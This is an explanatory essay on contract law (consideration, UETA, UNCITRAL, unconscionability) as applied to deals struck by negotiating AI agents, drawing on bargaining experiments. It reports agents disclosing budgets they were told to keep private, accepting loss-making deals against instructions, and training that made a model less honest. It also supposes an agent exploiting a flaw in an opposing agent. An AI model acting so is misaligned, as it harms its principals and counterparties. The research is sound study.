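# Legal tests for exploitative deals negotiated by AI agents

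## What makes a deal binding, and what changes when software negotiates it

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Courts in the United States, England, Australia and other common-law countries enforce most bargains as the parties struck them, even when one side did far better than the other. They refuse only on a short list of grounds. Three of these deal with exploitation: unconscionability, duress and undue influence, all of which judges developed in disputes between people.

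People and firms are starting to use AI agents to negotiate for them. An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that negotiates and concludes deals for someone, whether or not the law treats it as an agent. Its principal is the person or firm that it negotiates for and that the deal binds. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists five protocols that companies are developing to let AI agents shop and pay across different online stores. When two AI agents negotiate with each other, one may be better at it, and this capability gap may affect the price. Whether a court would undo the resulting deal depends first on how courts treat prices in general, and they mostly do not interfere with them.

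### The rule against weighing the price

In American law, a promise normally binds only if the other side gives or promises something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. This requirement does not protect people from bad bargains. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 1981 and that courts often follow. Once there is consideration, section 79 does not also require "equivalence in the values exchanged" or any gain or benefit to the person making the promise, according to the text in CALI's *Adequacy Doctrine*, a chapter of an open casebook.

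The 1949 Texas case *Batsakis v. Demotsis* shows how unequal an exchange courts will enforce. In April 1942, while Greece was starving under German occupation, Eugenia Demotsis signed a letter in Piraeus acknowledging that George Batsakis had lent her $2,000, which she would repay with 8 percent interest by the end of the war. She had actually received 500,000 drachmae, which she said were worth $25. The trial judge awarded Batsakis $750 plus interest, but the Court of Civil Appeals raised the principal to the full $2,000. It held that "mere inadequacy of consideration will not void a contract" and that Demotsis had received exactly what she contracted for.

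Demotsis had also pleaded that Batsakis knew of her distress when he exacted the promise. The trial court struck out that part of her answer, and she did not challenge the ruling on appeal, so the appeal judges ruled only on the price and not on how Batsakis had obtained the promise.

The usual defence of the rule begins with autonomy. A thing's worth depends on who wants it and how badly, and the parties know that best. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reprints the classic illustration, *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), in which an uncle promised his nephew $5,000 for giving up drink, tobacco, swearing and gambling until he turned 21. The uncle's executor objected that abstinence had only benefited the nephew. New York's highest court refused to inquire into whether it had. The promise was binding because the nephew had given up something he was free to do at his uncle's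 request.

Businesses also need certainty about their contracts. If a party could reopen a contract by proving that a better price was available, no price would be final until the deadline for suing had passed, and nobody could safely resell the goods or plan around the cost.

Judges are also poor at setting prices. *Exception In Exchange Of Fixed Values*, a passage from an older handbook by Clark, bases the rule against weighing the adequacy of consideration on the courts' inability to determine what value the parties attached to a thing. *Batsakis* supports this. The borrower valued the loan at $25, the lender valued it at $2,000, and the trial judge arrived at $750, a figure whose basis the appeal court had to guess. The same reasoning explains an exception where the law fixes the value of both things, since a court can then compare them. Clark reports an Indiana case in which the court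 found one cent inadequate consideration for a promise of $600. The drachmae in *Batsakis* apparently fell outside that exception because the Texas court treated the deal as a sale of foreign currency.

The rule is almost as old as consideration itself, according to Williston's *Adequacy Of Consideration*, but it has never satisfied everyone. In a passage that CALI reprints, the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin admitted that it leads to "seeming absurdities" in extreme cases and observed that courts occasionally resist applying it. Rakoff (2016), in *The Five Justices of Contract Law*, counts equal exchange among five principles of justice embedded in contract law, and separately lists a principle about advantages a party ought not to take. The separation is useful because one can object to a price or to how somebody got it, and courts have always been more willing to consider the second objection.

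### Reservation prices, surplus and bad deals

A small sale illustrates what "doing badly" means. A café will sell a used oven for no less than $6,000, and a bakery will pay no more than $9,000 for it. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each still prefers the deal to no deal. The $3,000 difference is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between them.

Let the seller's reservation price be *s*, the buyer's be *b*, and the price they agree on be *p*. The seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*, so the total gain is *b* − *s* whatever the price. Bargaining over the price only moves money from one side to the other. At $7,500 each side gains $1,500. At $8,900 the café gains $2,900 and the bakery $100, which is lopsided, but the bakery is still better off than with no deal. At $9,400 the bakery loses $400. Economists call such a deal individually irrational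 because it leaves one party worse off than no deal would.

Individual irrationality, meaning that a party would have done better to refuse the deal, is a poor test of exploitation, at least on its own. Demotsis, who had a hungry family in occupied Greece, may well have preferred 500,000 drachmae at once to $2,000 after the war. If so, her bargain was individually rational and still appalling. The test can also condemn ordinary deals. If similar ovens sell for $9,500, a judge would see nothing odd in a price of $9,400, though a bakery with no wish to resell the oven would have done better to keep its money.

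Section 79 doesn't help the bakery at either price. The clause on equivalence rules out a complaint about $8,900, and the clause on gain or benefit, on its face, rules out one about $9,400. The second complaint used to be rarer, because people haggling with their own money seldom knowingly exceed their own limit, whereas an AI agent, like a careless human broker, spends someone else's money.

### A contract that no human read

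Suppose now that two AI agents settle on $8,900 overnight and nobody at the café or the bakery reads the exchange. The two businesses still have a contract, because contract formation depends on what the parties outwardly express, not on what anyone is thinking at the moment of agreement. A firm that deploys a program with the power to accept offers has expressed its assent in advance to what the program accepts, much as vending machine owners have agreed to sales made while they sleep.

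Legislatures have removed most of the remaining doubt. In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for the states to enact. It applies where the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is any automated means that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it, so the term covers simple ordering scripts as well as AI agents.

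The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* still had UETA's uniform text as of March 2026. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies alongside it. A revision does not seem close. None of the seven new projects in the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* concerns UETA, though a list of new committees is only weak evidence about work already in progress.

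Under the final clause of UETA's Section 14, as it appears in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, the substantive law that applies to a contract determines its terms. UETA thus removes the objection that no human took part, but leaves every other rule of contract law unchanged.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted by consensus on 11 July 2024 and the UN General Assembly recommended to states that December. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without necessary human review, and it applies to negotiation as well as final acceptance. Under article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, an action by the system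 counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

The words "sole ground" are important because they leave courts free to refuse enforcement for other reasons, as UNCITRAL explains in its guide to article 5. In its remarks on the next article, which concerns contracts written in code, the guide lists prohibitions on unfair or unconscionable trade practices among the rules that still apply. Under article 10, a party that breaks a rule of law cannot escape the consequences merely because its software did it. These provisions aim to avoid separate legal regimes for deals made by people and deals made by machines. The fact that software negotiated a deal therefore does not, by itself, help a principal who regrets the deal or protect the one who benefited from it.

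A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and no state appears to have enacted UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL's status overview of 1 September 2026 has columns for its model laws up to the 2022 text on identity management, but none for automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2026). The six enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) counted for 2025 were of texts on electronic transferable records, cross-border insolvency and electronic commerce. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade does include automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. The UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session* lists automated contracting among the subjects on which the commission decided in July 2026 to do future work.

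Neither text was a response to hard bargaining between machines. UNCITRAL notes that while the Model Law was being drafted, businesses used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for trades under rules agreed beforehand, and it expected AI to take on "devising new negotiation strategies" only later. Such bargaining affects the old justifications for the rule on price differently. The argument from certainty still applies in full. The argument from autonomy fits less well, because nobody at the bakery ever judged the oven to be worth $8,900, although the bakery did choose to send an AI agent and could have given it a lower limit. Clark's point about the courts' ignorance is also somewhat weaker, because a principal may well write its reservation price into the AI agent's instructions, where a court could read it, whereas two human hagglers would have kept theirs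 in their heads.

### The grounds that remain

If courts will not weigh the price and the lack of a human reader is no defence, the bakery needs another ground for challenging the deal. According to Chest of Books' *Adequacy Of Consideration At Law Value Not Fixed In Money*, a section from an older treatise, courts disregard "the wisdom or folly of the parties" only if there was no mistake, misrepresentation, fraud, duress or undue influence. Unconscionability is another such ground in modern American law.

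A court may find a contract or term unconscionable and decline to enforce it when its content and the way the parties made it are together grossly unfair. Duress is an improper threat that induces a contract and leaves the threatened party no reasonable alternative. Undue influence is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other party or whom that party justifiably trusts.

Fraud and mistake both depend on somebody having got a fact wrong. If the café's AI agent states that the oven is two years old when it is nine, the bakery can complain of misrepresentation, and the relative skill of the two AI agents hardly matters. If both sides believe that the oven runs on gas when it is electric, that is mistake. Some electronic-commerce statutes have their own rules for correcting more mechanical errors, such as a slipped decimal point. By contrast, a court can find duress, undue influence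 or unconscionability even where every statement in the negotiation was true and both sides knew what they were buying.

These grounds also have different effects on a contract. A void contract, such as an agreement to commit a crime, never had legal effect. A voidable contract is valid until the wronged party chooses to set it aside, and that party may prefer to keep it. The bakery, for example, might resent how the café got its price but still want the oven. The distinction also affects later buyers. Someone who buys the oven in good faith from a person holding it under a voidable contract will generally own it, but not if the contract was void. Undue influence and most kinds of duress make a contract voidable. Courts have more discretion with unconscionability, and may strike out a single term and enforce the rest.

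None of this forbids hard bargaining, the lawful pursuit of the best terms one can get, including by using a stronger position. Suppose the café's AI agent is much more capable than the bakery's and gets its $8,900. It may have noticed that the bakery's agent was raising its offers by smaller and smaller steps, inferred that the limit was near $9,000, and held out. A good human negotiator does the same, and no court would object. But it may instead have discovered that the bakery's agent gives way whenever a message mentions a deadline, and so mentioned a genuine deadline forty times. In that case it told no lie and made no threat in the ordinary sense, but the bakery still paid close to its limit because the café's agent found and used a flaw in the bakery's software. When does a stronger AI agent's success stop being hard bargaining and give the other principal a way out of the deal?

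## What happens when a stronger AI agent bargains with a weaker one

Experiments can show, at least roughly, how much a stronger AI agent gains and in what form. The form matters because a principal can do badly in three ways. Suppose ovens like the café's sell for about $8,000 but take a month to arrive, so the bakery would pay up to $9,000 for the café's. At $7,900 the bakery pays a market price but gets the smaller share of the $3,000 surplus. At $8,900 it pays well above the market price, and at $9,400 it would be better off with no deal.

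Courts treat these outcomes differently. A larger share for one side is ordinary hard bargaining. A price far above the market can help prove unconscionability. A deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal mainly suggests that its own agent miscalculated or ignored its instructions, which may be unrelated to the opposing agent. Most of the experiments measure only how the surplus was split, so their headline results are less direct evidence of exploitation than they appear.

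### One office market, run four times

The most realistic test of a capability gap is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it done, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a price.

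Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They did not know which market counted, or that the models differed, until they had finished a survey.

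The copies let Anthropic compare prices for the same item in different markets. Across all 782 deals, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price gap was much larger for some items. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65.

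Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This 30 percent gap overstates the cost of having a weaker buying agent, because the two averages may cover different goods. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more than Opus buyers, less than half of the $5.55 difference between the averages. Anthropic notes that even the item-for-item estimates may be somewhat high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

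All of these comparisons concern how the surplus is divided. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, they gained $8 by selling at $38 or $35 by selling at $65, and a court would not consider either sale a bad deal.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect disappeared once Anthropic controlled for asking price. The agents were following their instructions; one, for example, haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck because its principal had requested it.

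A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had similar results. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books, and Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent put a pair of books in the same order as its principal 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants can therefore get them a poor deal even without a stronger opponent.

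### People with the weaker agent did not notice

After the office market closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had produced. Twenty-eight people had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus bundle and eleven preferred the Haiku bundle. This split could easily arise if nobody had a real preference, but 28 people are also too few to reveal a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people who got worse deals did not notice.

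These participants saw the results of all four markets, which no ordinary customer would. A principal who sees one price from one negotiation has even less chance of spotting what a better agent would have achieved. This matters legally because somebody who feels fairly treated has no reason to challenge a voidable contract. However, the participants were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, using money from their employer, and the typical item cost $12. A firm that had lost $50,000 on a machine might examine the deal more closely.

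### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

The other experiments are simulations in which no goods changed hands. Simulation makes it easy to run thousands of negotiations and to tell each agent exactly what a deal is worth to its principal.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes, with every model playing buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the effect of the capability gap, the researchers placed DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, on both sides and then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1. Weaker sellers accepted prices 7 to 14 percent lower than DeepSeek-R1 had, and since their costs had not changed,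 their profits must have fallen by a larger proportion.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers held one side fixed. The average discount off retail varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Part of the explanation may be that a weak buyer had less to lose than a weak seller. DeepSeek-R1 as a seller gave even its equal a discount of only about 6 percent, so a weak buyer could lose no more than those 6 points before it was paying the full retail price, while a weak seller could be pushed down to the wholesale price. The percentages in the replacement test are also rough, because they rest on 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, which means that homes dominate them. And the models are now old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest of the nine came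 out in spring 2025.

A larger experiment with later models found the same asymmetry. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into flagship, mid-tier and baseline tiers. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether expected demand is about 80 units or about 40. The agents must agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, so the seller's profit is *T* − 30*q* and the buyer's is 60 times its expected sales, minus *T*.

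Suppose demand is high and they agree on 80 units. Some customers may not turn up, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76, for about $4,560. The goods cost $2,400 to make, so the surplus is about $2,160.

In 480 of the negotiations, Liang and Xu set OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in these negotiations and in those between two copies of the same model.

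| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Principals who used the weaker model, GPT-5-mini, lost 2.7 points of the surplus when buying from GPT-5.2 and 14.4 points when selling to it. GPT-5.2 seems to have earned its advantage as a seller by holding out. Its negotiations with GPT-5-mini lasted 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was selling, and it made $931 instead of $680.

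Comparisons like these are equal-agent reruns, which repeat a negotiation with equally capable agents on both sides to estimate how much a principal lost because of the capability gap. The difficulty is that the estimate depends on which model both sides use in the rerun. In the table, the principal who used GPT-5-mini to buy from GPT-5.2 lost 2.7 points if the fair comparison is two copies of GPT-5.2, but 6.7 points if it is two copies of GPT-5-mini.

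### Why the more capable model does not always win

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini come from one company. A model's rank predicts its share of the surplus much less well when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models with one another in 1,440 negotiations. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller, although in negotiations with its own copies it had been slightly better than GPT-5.2 at finding the contract with the most surplus.

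Working out a good contract and insisting on a good share of it appear to be separate abilities. Gemini-3-Pro opened with offers that would give it 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to respond with its cost plus a margin. The differences between the companies' models largely remained when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, without written messages, so persuasive language cannot fully explain them. Liang and Xu do not claim to know what in the companies' training produced these habits.

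*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found similar quirks in six models available in late 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which score similarly on general benchmarks, bargained very differently. Opening offers closely predicted final prices, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when each negotiated with itself. This is consistent with the idea that a bold opening offer considerably improves the final price for the agent making it.

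Patience had a larger effect than either the provider or the tier. In the main experiment, each agent's instructions included a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each extra round of talks. A profit of $1,000 today is worth $900 a round later with a factor of 0.9, but only $400 with a factor of 0.4. An agent with a low factor loses so much by waiting that it should accept poor terms now, and an opponent that knows this can offer them. Both agents knew both factors. When two copies of a model negotiated, the buyer took 71 percent of the surplus if it was the more patient side and 40 percent if the seller was. Theory predicts about 91 and 13 percent, so the models responded to patience but split the surplus more evenly than predicted.

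In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, swapping which model bought and which sold moved the buyer's share by about 17 points, while patience moved it by about 40. These pairings are better evidence of how much capability gaps matter than Liang and Xu's calculation that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share and capability for only 8 percent. That calculation uses negotiations between two copies of the same model, where there was no capability gap to exploit. The factors in it also explain only about 15 percent of the total variation.

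Patience therefore still matters more than the quality of the agent, and the principal sets it. A bakery that tells its agent the oven must arrive by Friday may lose more than one that uses a cheaper agent, at least if the café's agent finds out. This is broadly consistent with the office experiment, where instructions to bargain hard achieved nothing, because those instructions changed an agent's manner, whereas a discount factor changes what the agent is trying to maximise. But when the seller made the first offer, buyers' agents earned most with a moderate level of patience.

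Among newer models, general capability is an even weaker guide to bargaining strength. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained small models to sell by rewarding them for good contracts. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, over contracts with seven to ten terms. Scores ran from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with a 0.3 penalty for failing to agree. A trained model with 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 0.601, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 in the same role and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504. The small model had matched both even before this training. Afterward, it usually opened by proposing most of the contract's terms at once, at levels that favored it.

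Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so nobody knows how reliable the method is. If it is reliable, a merchant could gain a considerable advantage from a cheap model whose bargaining strength wouldn't show up in general rankings. The training may also make the model less honest, since *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that training a small model for profit made it a stronger bargainer but less honest.

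The same researchers tested whether knowing the other side's reservation price helps an agent. They had five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. With all five models, the better-informed agent got the smaller share. When a Claude Opus 4.7 seller knew the buyer's reservation price, it got 28 percent of the surplus and the uninformed buyer got 69 percent. The uninformed agents usually opened with demands the other side could not meet, while the informed agents made milder opening demands and conceded more.

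*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the opposite, with a supplier's agent taking more of the surplus when it had privileged information about the purchaser. The two set-ups differ too much to say which result is typical. In court, a lopsided split is therefore weak evidence of a capability gap. The winner may have had a more patient principal or made a bolder opening offer, and may even have been the less capable model.

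### Paying more than the market price

A court can compare a contract with a market price, but few of the experiments include one. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, both agents knew the retail price. When the buyer's budget was 20 percent above retail, several of the weaker models paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller's agent often asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent disclosed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller's agent then based its price on that number. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

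These buyers all stayed within their budgets, so a spending limit would not have protected them. A budget is what a principal can afford, which may be far more than the goods are worth to it. The average discount also fell by nearly nine points as the budget rose, because agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit.

More recent models seem to do better, though the evidence is indirect. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business for a year and bought stock from simulated suppliers. An agent that accepts every opening quote scores 0.50 on the benchmark's bargaining scale. The models scored between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), so all of them talked suppliers down, some much further than others. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style. However, a supplier could set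 its opening quote above the market price.

The agents also rarely walked away. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. Agreeing this often is good when every negotiation has a surplus to divide, as theirs did, but it loses money when the terms on offer are worse than no deal.

### Accepting a deal worse than none

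Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose money. The baseline models still agreed to such contracts in 19.2 percent of their negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. Two baseline models accounted for nearly all of these deals, GPT-4o-mini with a rate of 36.2 percent and Qwen2.5-14B with 20.0 percent. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, is a reasoning model, and its rate was 2.9 percent.

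In 109 of the 138 errors, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 29 the seller sold below cost. A buyer can easily overpay by assuming it will sell every unit. If it orders 80 units to sell at $60 each, it might count on $4,800 in revenue and agree to pay $4,700. Its actual expected revenue is about $4,560, which leaves it with an expected loss of $140.

In all 138 cases the two agents were copies of the same model, so no stronger agent had outwitted a weaker one. The deals went wrong because an agent could not do the arithmetic or did not check the result against its instructions. When different flagship models negotiated with each other, only 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in an individually irrational deal, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. These results do not show that a cunning opponent steers a weak agent into such deals more often, though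 it might well do so. When a principal complains of a deal that left it worse off than no deal, the only cause may be its own software.

Agents also broke their price limits many times in the older experiment, by Zhu and colleagues. The small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases as a buyer and sold below wholesale cost in 7.9 percent as a seller. GPT-3.5 came next, at about 6 percent for both. Capability was not the only factor, since o3, the best bargainer of the nine, exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of cases and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4 percent. All the budget violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price, and Zhu and colleagues had deliberately set some budgets so low that the only correct response was to refuse.

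Newer models still sometimes make such errors. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents over goods that cost the seller 35 and were worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, the seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted. The buyer would have lost 13.6, and only a safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade. This example is an illustration, so it does not show how often the error occurs.

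Companies that use AI agents for purchasing can install similar safeguards. Liang and Xu left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround real procurement systems because they wanted to measure the models alone. Nobody in these experiments had a lawyer read the contract either, as a firm making a large purchase normally would. A check against the bakery's limit would have stopped the deal at $9,400 but allowed it at $8,900. To challenge that price, the bakery would have to show that something was wrong with how the café's agent got it.

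## Procedural unconscionability and the lack of a real choice

In the United States, complaints about how someone obtained a price usually fall under unconscionability. The modern rule is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model code of business law that most states adopted in the 1960s. The text in the New York State Senate's *Unconscionable Contract or Clause* allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract, or any clause of it, that was unconscionable "at the time it was made". A judge, not a jury, decides this after both sides have had a chance to present evidence about the deal's commercial setting, purpose and effect.

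Section 2-302 covers sales of goods. *Unconscionable Contracts* (2016), from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, explains that Section 208 of the *Restatement* has nearly the same wording but applies to contracts in general. A 1996 comment on the website of the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes describes the rule as part of the common law. The same test therefore applies whether an AI agent books a hotel room or buys an oven.

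Neither text defines "unconscionable". The test in the UCC's official comment, which the D.C. Council reprints, is whether the clauses are "so one-sided as to be unconscionable". *Sliding Scales of Justice* calls this definition circular. According to the comment, the rule is meant to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to disturb an allocation of risks because one side had superior bargaining power. This counts against a principal whose only complaint is that the other agent was stronger.

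Courts judge unconscionability as of the time the deal was made, so the bakery's $8,900 price does not become unconscionable if used ovens fall to $5,000 the following week. Presumably the bakery also could not complain that a better agent came out a month later. A rerun of the negotiation with equal agents, if offered as evidence, should therefore use models that were available on the day of the deal.

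Courts now distinguish procedural unconscionability, which is unfairness in how a contract was made, from substantive unconscionability, which is unfairness in its terms. Most courts require both, though a growing majority let strong proof of one make up for weaker proof of the other.

### The stereo and the $218 stipend

Courts still quote the formula for unconscionability from the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Walker-Thomas sold furniture on installment in Washington, and its printed form contract spread each payment across everything the customer was still paying for. The customer therefore owed something on every item until she had paid for all of them, and the store could repossess all of them if she missed a payment.

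In April 1962 Ora Lee Williams owed $164 on earlier purchases when she bought a stereo for $514.95, which raised her debt to $678. If the store divided her payments in proportion to what she owed, about $2.40 of every $10 went to the older goods, so she would not have finished paying for them until she had paid off the stereo. She soon defaulted, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. The store knew her circumstances, since the back of the stereo contract listed her social worker's name and the $218 monthly government stipend on which she supported herself and seven children.

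The local courts condemned the store's conduct but thought they had no power to help. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above them, held that they did. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms "unreasonably favorable to the other party". Gross inequality of bargaining power often removes a meaningful choice. A court should also ask whether each party, given their education, had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, or whether the seller hid them in fine print.

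The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the contract was unconscionable, because the trial court had made no findings on the point. In dissent, Judge Danaher wrote that Williams seemed to have known exactly where she stood. He urged caution because the ruling could affect thousands of installment sales, including those by stores that charged more to cover the risk of selling to poor customers.

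### Oppression and surprise

In *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), the California Court of Appeal divided procedural unconscionability into oppression and surprise. Oppression means that unequal bargaining power left one side with no real negotiation and no meaningful choice. Surprise means that the party relying on a term hid it in a long printed form.

The case concerned a machine that sorts produce by weight. C. Alex Abatti, an experienced farmer who had never grown tomatoes, bought one from FMC in 1974 for about $32,000. It could not keep up with the harvest, and much of the crop spoiled. One clause on the back of FMC's form disclaimed all warranties, and another excluded consequential damages, the losses that follow from a breach, such as a ruined crop. The court refused to enforce either clause.

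The evidence of surprise was fairly ordinary. The clauses were in the middle of the back page, FMC's salesmen had shown Abatti the form only casually, and nobody suggested that he turn it over. He testified that he never read the back. However, the warranty disclaimer was in large bold type, and Abatti could have read it or asked a lawyer. The court thought it might still be reasonable that he did neither, because the terms were complex and FMC had said nothing about them.

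To show oppression, Abatti could point to the difference in size. He farmed 8,000 acres with five regular employees, while FMC's farm machinery division alone had sales of $40 million. More importantly, FMC's salesmen had no authority to change anything on the back of the form. FMC said it negotiated individual contracts in special cases, but it had never told Abatti so.

A contract of adhesion is a standard form that the stronger party presents on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, such as the terms behind a website's "I agree" button. Boliek's *Upgrading Unconscionability*, which draws on a dataset of more than 7,000 court decisions, argues that consumers could use the doctrine against such terms more than they do.

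Oppression can exist without surprise. In *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), a successful rock promoter signed a form that let the musicians' union choose the arbitrator for any dispute. He knew the clause well from long experience. But the union represented nearly all significant musicians and insisted on its own forms, so he could not stay in business without signing them. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause.

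A more recent case involved extreme surprise. Evangelina Yanez Fuentes signed an arbitration agreement when she applied for a job at a car dealership, and sued after losing the job while on leave for cancer treatment. The text was blurry and "nearly unreadable", according to Proskauer's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc., 19 Cal. 5th 93 (2026)*. The arbitration clause fit 900 words into about three vertical inches, according to JD Supra's *Tiny Fonts, Narrow Holding*. In February 2026, the California Supreme Court held that bad print is generally only a procedural defect and does not make the terms themselves unfair, and it sent the case back to the trial court. Judges must still examine hard-to-read terms closely and should resolve ambiguities against whoever drafted them, according to Seyfarth's *California High Court Says Contract Illegibility Warrants Increased Substantive Scrutiny* (2026).

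Businesses usually lose these arguments because courts assume that they understand commercial terms better than consumers do and have more economic power. Abatti and Graham were exceptions. Abatti knew nothing about sorting machines, relied on FMC's advice, and was given a form that FMC's salesmen could not change. Graham had no other way to book musicians. A bakery that buys a used oven from a café of about the same size could not normally make either argument.

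### What machine reading does to surprise

People seldom read standard terms. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) cites research in which only about 0.2 percent of software buyers opened the license agreement for at least a second. It also cites an estimate that reading privacy policies would take the average person 40 minutes a day. An AI agent can read a long contract in seconds. If the café's agent sends the full terms as plain text, including a clause that excludes all liability if the oven fails, the bakery can hardly argue that the café hid the clause.

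The *Fuentes* ruling may strengthen the café's position. Under that ruling, hard-to-read print counts only toward procedural unconscionability, so the objection to a blurred page may disappear if an agent can read it. If the court had treated tiny print as a fault in the term itself, the objection would have remained no matter how well the agent could read.

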